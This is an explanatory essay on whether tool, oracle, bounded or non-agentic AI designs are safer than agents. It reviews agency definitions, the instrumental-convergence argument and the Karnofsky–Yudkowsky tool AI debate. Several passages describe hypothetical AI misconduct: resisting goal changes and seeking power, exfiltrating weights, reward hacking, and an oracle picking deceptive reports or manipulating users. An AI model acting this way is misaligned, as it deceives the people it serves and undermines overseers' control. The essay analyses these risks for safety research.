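# Whether Some Types of Advanced AI Would Be Safer Than Others

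## What is being compared, and what "safer" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much they do on their own. Some answer a question and stop. Others take an instruction, such as fixing a software bug, and work through it unaided, opening files, running code, checking the result and trying again. Such a system is an agent, which roughly means that it chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. The leading AI companies now put much of their effort into agents.

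Some researchers think agents are the dangerous way to build advanced AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue for systems that explain and predict while people act. Others have proposed tools that display options, oracles that only answer questions, services that each do one bounded task, systems that plan only a short way ahead, and systems whose reasoning people can read or check. Critics reply that agents will outcompete all of these, or that the supposed non-agents will turn out to be agents. Much of this dispute arises because people make different assumptions about which part of a system a proposal changes and which harms the change should prevent.

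### Four layers of a system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, separates the AI model from the AI system. GPT-5 is a model. ChatGPT is a system, which puts several models behind a chat window and adds web access and content processing. Comparing designs takes a slightly finer cut, into four layers:

- the training signal, which is whatever the training process scores the model on;
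- the model itself, the network that comes out of training;
- the scaffold, ordinary code around the model that feeds it inputs, calls it repeatedly and connects it to tools;
- the affordances, the actions the whole system is able to take, such as running code, sending messages or spending money.

Today's training signals come mostly from two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers show a neural network billions or trillions of examples, much of it text, and have it predict how each passage continues. The network consists of simple units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the real continuation more probable. This runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that is good at continuing text. The model is scored against text that people have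 already written, so its outputs can't change what counts as right. But people plan, bargain and lie, and their writing reflects this. Bengio and colleagues therefore count imitation of humans as one of two main ways a model could acquire dangerous goals.

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, usually after pretraining. The model produces an output, something scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from people's preferences between outputs, or from a mechanical check, such as whether an answer in mathematics is correct or a program runs. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results its outputs produce. Developers have used it to get models to write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before answering. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, which may not be what developers intended.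 *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head because researchers rewarded it for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes.

The same model can be built into very different systems. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that language models are not particularly agentic on their own but become more so in a fairly simple arrangement where a user states an objective, the model writes a plan, and software carries out the plan and returns the results so that the model can revise it. Affordances also vary widely. Bengio and colleagues give the extreme case of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world at all. An AI on a sealed computer can do slightly more, because it exchanges words with its operators. With internet access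 it can do far more, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

The claim that "language models are safe because they only predict text" is about the training signal and ignores the scaffold, which a customer might write in an afternoon. The layers also differ in how easily somebody can undo a restriction. Granting a system a new permission takes moments, while retraining takes data and skill, though less than one might hope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model.

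### Routes to catastrophe

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, sorts severe harms by where the fault lies. In misuse, a user deliberately has the system do harm. In misalignment, the system pursues or favours outcomes that its developers and users did not intend; Shah and colleagues narrow this to harm that the system causes knowingly. In an accident, which they call a "mistake", the system does not know that its output will do harm. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. Structural harms arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where correcting any single one of them would not have helped.

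These risks can overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to smuggle out a copy of its weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The DeepMind group considers accidents much less likely to be severe than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already works well against failures that nobody intends.

Some researchers worry as much about a slow version of the structural route as about a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose influence over key social systems through "incremental AI development", without any single leap in capability or any overtly hostile AI.

 

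*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, AI Impacts' catalogue of arguments and counterarguments, describes the simplest mechanism, in which AI becomes better than people at making decisions, people hand over more and more decisions to it, and eventually they lose control. The catalogue also lists the counterargument that owners of far superior software do not generally seem to lose power to it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, adds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI.

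A design can block one route to harm and leave others open. An oracle with no goals would still answer a poisoner's question. Bengio and colleagues concede that their own proposal could be misused in this way, and add that a bad actor could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do to reach some goal, doing it, and reporting the result back to it. One argument in the AI Impacts list is that AI speeds up the development of dangerous technologies and puts them within more people's reach, which requires no misaligned agent. An AI adviser that outperforms every minister could also make ministers redundant, whether or not it has goals of its own.

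Reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out that a would-be dictator needs an AI that reliably does what its operator wants, which is what alignment research tries to produce. They think this tradeoff depends on the technique, and that some approaches could reduce misalignment without helping misuse. Still, evidence that a design is less prone to misalignment is only part of the evidence needed to show that it is less dangerous.

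### Instrumental goals

Most of the case against agents concerns misalignment, and most of the worry about misalignment comes from an argument about instrumental goals, which a system seeks because they help with many other goals. Omohundro (2008) claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would show certain "drives" unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*.

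Suppose an agent's goal concerns the state of the world next year. If the agent is still running then, it can probably do something to bring that state about, so it has a reason to keep running. It is also more likely to succeed if nobody changes its goal in the meantime, so it has a reason to resist such changes. It has a reason to acquire resources too, because they help with almost any goal. The agent needs no malice or fear of death to have these reasons. Bostrom pairs this argument with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can count on a system being kinder because it is more intelligent.

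Getting from there to catastrophe takes several more premises. Thorstad sets out a version due to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which all of the following hold by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful agentic systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways.
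5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Someone who proposes building non-agents can accept premises 3 to 6. They are betting that people can resist the incentives in premise 2, or get most of what they want from something other than agents.

Thorstad himself objects to the inference that agents will pursue power because it is useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument requires agents that would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power, which is a far stronger claim than that power is useful. He grants that training can instil the wrong goals to some degree, but finds that no known example comes close to the degree required. He also reports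 asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that a model can state the right answer, but it is little evidence of how a system would behave after heavy training on outcomes, with the shortcut actually open to it. Even so, he has identified a real gap in the argument between power being useful and agents pursuing it at humanity's expense.

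Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about, with a larger set meaning more power. He shows that, on several precise definitions of "larger", an agent with randomly drawn goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the less powerful one. But many pairs of options have no ranking, and nobody can predict which of the two an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. For example, with ten possible outcomes, a "veto" option might let the agent rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, while a "boost" option might let it raise one to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the veto, which is certain to satisfy it, while the boost has a 92% chance. If the agent instead wants only one outcome, it prefers the boost, which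 gives it a 25% chance rather than 11%.

This limit matters less the more power an agent could gain. Tarsney models agents that maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted value of outcomes), and most of them would have reason to seek nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly. So the argument predicts little about an agent with too many rivals to hope to dominate, and much more about one with a realistic chance of taking control. Tarsney does not claim that actual AI systems will have random goals.

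The content of the goals matters too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, with closed ones, such as having fun tonight, and argue that extreme amounts of power help much more with open-ended goals. The worry is greatest when a system has goals that reach far into the future, enough knowledge to see how power would serve them, and the means to acquire it. Designers can intervene on each of these conditions. Bengio and colleagues suggest narrowing what a system knows, restricting its actions, shortening its plans, or adding a guardrail, a separate component that estimates the harm of a proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

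### What "safer" means

One design is safer than another if it does the same amount of useful work with less total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment, misuse, accidents and gradual loss of human influence.

The condition "for the same amount of useful work" makes a large difference to the comparison. If two systems have the same knowledge and reasoning ability, one that can only answer has fewer ways to do damage than one that can act, but its owner also gets less done. Suppose an adviser carries one tenth of an agent's risk per hour of use, but needs four hours for what the agent finishes in one, because a person has to read and carry out every step. For the same work, the adviser carries four tenths of the agent's risk. Its developer might close the gap in usefulness by making the adviser more capable, but this may also change its risk per hour. Comparing systems at equal usefulness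 is harder than comparing them at equal capability, but it is closer to the choice that a buyer or a regulator faces.

A design can be safer in this sense and still do little for the world, because the other systems go on running. Let the total risk from everybody's use of agents be 1.00. Nobody knows what that unit is worth: AI Impacts reports that the median expert in various groups often puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI somewhere between 0.4% and 5%, and cautions that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting. Now introduce a design with one tenth of the risk per use, and let it take 20% of the market. The new total is

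0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82.

Making the system ten times safer reduces total risk by 18%, and making it perfectly safe would only bring the total down to 0.80. A much cruder design that only halved the risk per use would bring the total down to 0.60 if it took 80% of the market. The reasons buyers may prefer agents therefore affect safety as well as sales.

The sum assumes that risks can be added together, which is reasonable while they are small. If catastrophe were already 95% likely, the same 18% cut in the underlying hazard would lower that probability only to about 91%. The sum also assumes that each use of the new design replaces a use of an agent. If new customers adopt the design and nobody gives up an agent, the total rises slightly, to 1.02.

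The assumption most likely to fail is that the new design leaves the remaining agents as dangerous as before. If the design also serves as a guardrail on those agents and halves their risk, the total drops to 0.42, and most of that reduction comes from systems that are still agents. But if developers use the design to build more capable agents, and the risk from the remaining 80% of the market rises by a quarter, the total is 1.02 again.

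## What makes a system an agent

To replace agents with something safer, we have to be able to tell the two apart, and the rough definition of an agent leaves many cases open. For example, a chess program chooses moves because they lead to winning, yet nobody worries about it. Economists and computer scientists use a stricter definition from decision theory, in which a rational agent acts as though it has beliefs and preferences and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real system does this exactly, but Bengio and colleagues still call a system an agent if it maximises expected utility only approximately. This makes agency a matter of degree, so we need to identify which properties a system can have more or less of.

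### Components of agency

The research organisation LawZero is developing the non-agentic system that Bengio and his co-authors proposed. LawZero's overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), bases agency on three "pillars": affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. A weighing scale has almost no affordances because it can only display a number. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

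Goal-directedness is hard to define. One criterion is that a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A program that sorts medical scans into healthy and diseased has no preference between the labels if its training only rewards it for putting high probability on the correct one. If the developers count mistakes on diseased scans double, the program favours "diseased" for a reason that isn't in the scans, so by this criterion it has a preference. A system can therefore be slightly goal-directed and still be harmless.

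Fornasiere and colleagues call a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars, and claim that removing any one substantially reduces the risk. This helps only if designers can separate the pillars. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, praises the three-way split but contends that enough intelligence leads "trivially" to the other two. It is easy to imagine intelligence leading to affordances, because a clever system that can only talk might persuade its operators to give it more. It is less obvious that intelligence leads to goals, since a system can know how to reach many outcomes without preferring any of them.

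A different list comes from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They decline to draw a line between agents and non-agents, and name four characteristics that tend to increase agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anybody telling it how;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between;
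- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained for a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

A literature review shows how one system can be more agentic than another. Someone using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes the summary. A more agentic system is given only the topic and does the rest. WebGPT, a language model that browses the web, could already do this to some extent.

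This list does not include intelligence, and directness of impact is not quite the same as affordances. An AI adviser to a head of government has little direct impact, because a person makes each decision, but its advice could still have large effects. Chan and colleagues describe many factory robots, by contrast, as highly autonomous but without agency, because they run unattended for long periods yet affect only the product in front of them.

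*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much control the model has over the program around it. The lowest level is a "simple processor", where the program just prints the model's output. In a "router", the model's output decides which branch of the program runs. In a "tool call", the model picks a function and its inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides what to do next and whether to continue, and a "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

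"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" is not entirely clear about which systems it would rule out. Its table of levels requires only that the model create and execute new code, while its argument is directed at code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding assistant confined to a sealed test machine fits the first description but arguably not the second. Companies already sell assistants that write and run code, so a regulator's choice between the two wordings could determine whether those products are banned.

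All three accounts treat agency as a matter of degree and count a system as more agentic when it does more without a person. They differ over goals. A chess engine is goal-directed on LawZero's account, since it prefers winning to losing, but if it merely prints its next move, it ranks at the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. A model trained only to imitate text reaches the top of that scale once someone wraps it in a program that runs whatever code it writes, because the scale is based on the scaffold around a model rather than its training signal. Mitchell and colleagues chose this deliberately, because philosophers usually explain agency through mental states such as beliefs and desires, which AI systems are not known to have. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) likewise observes that AI researchers apply much looser conditions to machines than anyone applies to people,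 and adopts a definition based on a causal test that avoids the question of mental states.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, however well it stops the water, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

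Their worked example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. Now the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The odds reverse, and a mouse that is after cheese switches to the left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed put and the ice began to send it the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that just had a habit of turning right would do neither.

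The experimenter can also find out which outcome the mouse is after. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. By repeating such interventions on every variable, Kenton and colleagues can identify which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals, provided they can measure and alter each variable and the system has a chance to notice the changes.

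They use the method to find a flaw in an earlier safety argument. One of them, Tom Everitt, had proposed with other colleagues a content recommender that is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. That group concluded that the recommender would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Their conclusion depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations also changes the predicted clicks, and so changes what the system learns to recommend. By the causal test, the recommender may then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

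### Does assuming a goal help to predict it?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to something when this helps us predict what it does. The paper measures how goal-directed a system is by how much attributing goals to it improves those predictions.

Take an animal that can turn towards food or away from it, and turns towards it 9 times in 10. The first step is to write down what somebody would predict who assumed only that the animal wants food, at some unknown level of competence. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success. For a single choice, this makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β = 0 means acting at random and a larger β means a more reliable pursuit of the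 goal. The second step is to find the β that best fits the animal. With a utility of +1 for food and −1 for no food, this is β = ln 3, which predicts a turn towards food with probability 0.9. The last step is to compare the average log-probability that this prediction gives to the animal's actual moves with the log-probability from pure guessing:

(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

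The unit is the nat, which measures information in natural logarithms. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of an animal that turns towards the food 8 times in 10, which scores 0.19 nats. An animal that never misses scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that turns at random scores 0. An animal that turns towards the food 18 times in 20 scores 0.37 nats per choice, and over those 20 choices the assumption that it wants food makes its record about 1,600 times as probable as guessing does.

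Oddly, an animal that always runs away from the food also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, though adding a minus sign would fix this. More usefully, a system always scores zero for outcomes it cannot affect, so the measure partly accounts for the system's affordances.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a simulated agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff. They didn't give the algorithm the agent's goal, so it had to search for the one that best explained the agent's behaviour. The agent scored 26.1 when it acted randomly 10% of the time and 0.09 when it did so 90% of the time. In a second experiment, they kept the agent's behaviour optimal but enlarged its target from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger target is easier to reach by chance.

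Unlike the causal test, this one gives a degree instead of a yes or no. It also avoids an arbitrary step in Kenton and colleagues' method, which finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller includes the rules governing ice and cheese as separate variables.

The predictive test is limited to the situations in which somebody ran the system and the outcomes somebody thought to measure. A system would score low for a goal that makes no difference to its behavior until a rare opportunity arises. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness is not evidence of its absence. They also prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. This can help in detecting distant goals, but only if somebody measures the relevant part of tomorrow's state.

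### Six systems

The table applies the definitions to six familiar systems in their ordinary form.

| System | Goal-directed? | What it can do | Level of autonomy | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, towards a set temperature | Switch a heater | None, as it contains no learned model | No |
| Route planner | Yes, towards quick journeys | Display a route | Simple processor | Only to changes in its road data |
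| Chess engine | Yes, towards winning | Make moves in a game | At or near the bottom | Depends on how it picks moves |
| Protein-structure predictor | No | Output a shape | Simple processor | No |
| Chatbot | Usually, after fine-tuning | Send text to a reader | Simple processor | Often, if someone tells it |
| Chatbot in a loop with tools | Yes, towards the task it gets | Whatever the tools allow | Multi-step or fully autonomous | Usually, because it sees the results |

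The two formal tests give different results for the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues imagine rewiring a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent by itself. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. The thermostat does very well on the predictive test, because in a normal house, assuming that it is keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts its switching almost perfectly, which is worth up to 0.69 nats per decision.

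The disagreement matters little for thermostats, but it also applies to most models trained by reinforcement learning. The network is frozen once training ends, so it would need retraining to adapt if its actions began to have different effects. Such a model can still pursue a goal very competently in conditions that resemble its training. Kenton and colleagues therefore recommend including the process that created a system when looking for goal-directed behaviour.

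The same split exists among chess programs. Bengio and colleagues distinguish engines that search through possible continuations from neural networks that propose a move immediately. If the rules changed so that delivering checkmate lost the game, an engine that searches would start avoiding checkmate once it was given the new rules, while the network would keep playing for it until someone retrained it. Before the change, the two might have played identical moves and got identical scores on the predictive test.

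Holden Karnofsky, an advocate of tool AI, used a route planner as his model of a safe system. A route planner adapts when a road closes because it receives the closure as data. But if drivers started doing the opposite of whatever it displayed, an ordinary planner would keep displaying the same routes. It optimises journeys on a map without trying to influence the person reading it, which is probably what people mean when they call it a tool.

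The protein-structure predictor takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and outputs a probable shape. Its output cannot change how the protein folds, so it scores zero for goal-directedness towards the real shape. But if the chosen outcome is instead that the prediction matches the real shape, an accurate predictor scores very high. Investigators can therefore make such a system look like an agent or not by choosing the outcome. Outcomes further out in the world, such as what laboratories do with the prediction, are more informative, and a predictor trained only on known structures has had no training signal from them.

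A chatbot's weights are frozen too, but users can tell it about a change. If a user says that someone has swapped two buttons on a machine, a good chatbot will recommend the other button. Its goals are harder to classify. Fornasiere and colleagues regard a model of human text as not goal-directed in itself, but say developers can easily make it goal-directed by training it to follow instructions or win people's approval. A prompt that sets a goal can have a similar effect without such training, because the model imitates people, who pursue goals.

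Calling the same chatbot in a loop with tools doesn't change its weights, but it moves the system from the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale to one of the top two levels. The system also rises on all four of Chan and colleagues' characteristics, because it works out its own steps, acts without a person in between, keeps a goal from one call to the next, and makes each decision in light of the last. A safety assessment of the chatbot alone would miss most of these changes.

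### What each safer design would remove

Tools and oracles have fewer affordances, or more exactly less direct impact, because a person stands between their output and the world. They may still be as intelligent as their developers can make them, and may even have goals. Proposals for pure predictors instead try to limit goal-directedness through the training signal. Scientist AI combines both approaches, limiting goal-directedness and affordances while keeping intelligence. Whether such training keeps goal-directedness out of a model is a separate question, and researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness in language models.

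Bounded services reduce underspecification because people decide what each component is for and how the components fit together. They may also narrow what each component knows and can do. Limits on planning shorten the period over which a system's decisions serve a goal. Limits on optimisation leave the goal unchanged but reduce how hard the system pursues it, which roughly corresponds to a smaller β in the animal example.

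A system can have readable reasoning and still have every component of agency. Readable reasoning lets people inspect how a system arrives at its actions, which addresses the weakness of tests that look only at behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a neural network might reveal which outcomes it is directed towards, and that this finding could be more reliable in unfamiliar conditions than a behavioural score. In 2024, however, they considered the techniques too immature to rely on.

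## Systems that advise but do not act

Tools and oracles are the most direct way to limit what an AI system does, because they show a person an answer and then stop. The two overlap so much that some writers treat them as the same, but the original argument for tools depends on a difference between them.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides possible advanced systems into four "castes". Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for people reading the book together, summarises three of them:

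- an oracle does nothing but answer questions;
- a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another;
- a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may reach far into the future.

The fourth caste is the tool, which Bostrom defines as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour" (*Superintelligence 16*, the next guide in the series).

Suppose a town wants a bridge. An oracle would supply a design when asked. A genie would build the bridge and wait for its next command. A sovereign with a mandate to improve transport might choose the site itself, or dig a tunnel instead. A tool would resemble today's engineering software, which calculates the cost and strength of various designs and displays the results.

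Each caste could more or less imitate the others, so Bostrom treats them as different approaches to control rather than different levels of ability. He considers a genie more dangerous than an oracle. If people had to confine a genie very tightly, it might be better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints. But he doesn't think the overall safety ranking is obvious, partly because when a system does whatever it is told, the outcome depends on the person giving the orders.

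An oracle may or may not be an agent. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that people worried about AI had considered only oracles that are agents. He said so in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. Part of the critique also circulated as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In one version, he wrote, the oracle has goals that conflict with ours, and people keep it in a sealed box and extract answers from it. In another, designers give it the goal of answering helpfully, which may be as hard as giving an agent good goals. What he called a tool, by contrast, has no goals.

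The goal of answering well can give an AI reasons to influence people and the world. An oracle that aims to get as many answers right as possible over the next ten years has a reason to steer people toward easier questions and to make the world simpler and more predictable, since both would help it answer correctly. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists both among Bostrom's concerns about oracles. A program that only calculates an answer to the current question gains nothing from making later questions easier.

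### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky's case for tools has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Working out the best action is a separate step from carrying it out, so programmers can keep the first step and leave out the second.
2. A system that only reports its calculations has nothing to gain from deceiving the person who reads them.
3. A tool is therefore far safer than an agent, and still extremely useful.

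Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of an advisory system. A user who dislikes its route can change the settings and get another, and a person still has to drive the car. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way or could easily be made to, so he expected the same of advanced AI unless somebody explained why it couldn't.

He had already sketched the program a year earlier, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published the notes of their call and the emails that followed. The program takes a request and runs through these steps:

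1. `construct_utility_function` turns the request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumes that this takes no more than a human-level understanding of what the speaker wants.
2. A `foreach` loop goes through every action on a fixed list of possible actions.
3. For each action, `prediction_function` estimates the outcome from a fixed set of data. Karnofsky imagines the method that people use to make predictions, running on much better hardware.
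4. `utility_function` applies the scoring rule to the predicted outcome.
5. If the score is higher than any so far, the program stores the action as the new leader.
6. `report` displays the winning action. It breaks the action into parts and shows what would probably happen at different times and under different assumptions.

Replacing `report` in the last line with a command to carry out the winning action would turn the program into an agent. As written, the program can't even collect more data. It can report that more data would help, and a person can decide whether to collect them.

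### Is planning separable from acting?

Tallinn was worried about `prediction_function`, which he called a rug under which Karnofsky had swept every difficulty. A powerful system asked a very hard question, such as whether a famous mathematical conjecture is true, might seize more and more computing hardware to answer it. Karnofsky replied that a prediction is only a calculation. People estimate the consequences of actions without performing them, and he saw no reason why a computer couldn't do the same.

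Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, gave the institute's answer in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He lists four parts of the program that nobody had explained: how it understands what the user wants, how it models the world, how it finds a good plan without trying every plan, and how it explains the plan to the user. He argues that building these safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

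A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10<sup>20</sup> versions. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. Any real planner therefore has to take shortcuts, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. The plan it finds depends on those shortcuts as well as on the scoring rule, so it may have features that nobody asked for.

Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new algorithms. A system that outplanned humanity would similarly have to do original research and write its own programs, rather than just run a fixed formula on fixed data.

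Such research is still not the same as acting on the world, since it could in principle all take place on a sealed computer. Karnofsky's first premise seems right for a calculation whose steps and resources programmers have fixed in advance, but it is much less certain for an open-ended research process that can acquire more machines. Such a process might also develop goals nobody gave it, which is a separate problem.

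Separating planning from acting also has a drawback, because a simple program can recombine them. Tallinn imagined someone writing a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks the tool which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably, though not definitely, turn the tool into something that acts.

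Yudkowsky also disputes the claim that software normally advises. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software they interact with and overlook the rest. These examples show that people often have good reasons not to separate planning from acting, but not that the two are inseparable, since an engineer could make a car display its recommended fuel mixture and wait for the driver's approval.

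### Does a tool have nothing to gain from deception?

The second premise is easy to accept for a route on a map, because the user can see the route. It is harder to accept when the calculation is too large or too unfamiliar to display. Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess computer that recommends moving a pawn. The complete explanation for the move is a tree of billions of possible positions. Similarly, if a tool outputs a DNA sequence and a prediction that the resulting protein will cure cancer, a biologist cannot confirm the prediction by reading the sequence.

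Some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Gwern mentions computer science problems whose solutions a person can easily verify, and it would be foolish not to use an oracle for those. A proposed protein is harder to check, but a laboratory could make it and test it on cells. A plan to reform a country's economy can't be tested this way, and people would learn whether it worked mainly by carrying it out.

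Users who repeatedly have to take a tool's answers on faith will probably ask for one that makes its plans understandable. Yudkowsky thinks the trouble starts with this request. To meet it, the designers might have the system predict how the user will react to each possible explanation and choose among explanations on that basis. The tool would then select its words for their effect on the user, and the result would depend on which effect the designers had told it to score.

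### The cheapest cure

Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. To illustrate with invented numbers, a $2,000 course of a drug cures 95% of patients, and a $10 overdose of something else kills anyone who takes it, which also gets rid of the disease. The system's designers award 100 points if the disease is gone and subtract one point for every $100 spent.

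If the system scores each plan as if the patient carried it out, the drug gets 0.95 × 100 − 20 = 75 points and the overdose gets 100 − 0.1 = 99.9. The system therefore recommends the overdose, and an honest report includes the fact that it is fatal. The patient refuses, so the terrible first answer does no harm. He adds that he would like to survive and gets the drug on the second attempt.

The report could instead be scored by what happens after the patient reads it. An honest description of the overdose would then get 0 points, because the patient would ignore it and stay ill. An honest description of the drug would still get 75, assuming that he follows the advice. But if the system could describe the overdose as a cheap new cure, and nine patients in ten would believe it, that report would get 0.9 × 99.9 ≈ 90 points, so the system would choose the false description.

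**One way to score the report is by how accurate the patient's expectations turn out to be.** The score is the probability that the patient, having read the report, gives to what then happens. The honest report on the drug leaves him 95% confident of a cure, so on average it scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.91. Another report could tell him that he will die soon whatever he does. If it leaves him 99% sure of this, and he gives up treatment and dies in 99% of cases, it scores 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.98. The second report scores higher, though it is less useful, because believing it leads the patient to give up treatment and die as predicted. Self-fulfilling predictions are also a problem for systems built only to predict.

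Karnofsky's program uses the first rule. Its loop scores actions, and it calls `report` only after it has picked one. Grace likewise says in *Superintelligence 16* that designers can avoid this kind of deception by having the tool search for a good plan instead of words that would bring about a good result. A horrible plan can then score highest even if the user is certain to reject it, because the scoring does not reward hiding what is horrible about it. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a LessWrong discussion, also describes a tool as a system that chooses its answer separately from how to present it, though one participant adds that a system would behave in the bad way only if somebody specifically programmed it to.

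This reply fully addresses the lie in the example, but it works only if the designers can write a `report` function that explains plans well without being scored on its readers' reactions. In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposed a fixed printing procedure and another fixed procedure to answer questions such as "What will be its effect on X?" People would use these to examine the plan, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and then carry out the plan by other means.

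Yudkowsky answered that every action has far too many effects to list, so the procedure must leave nearly all of them out. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. The program may describe the two plans identically unless it includes some information about people valuing music. To select which effects to mention, the procedure needs a model of what matters to people. Tools were supposed to avoid the problem of human values, but it arises again when the program has to write a summary.

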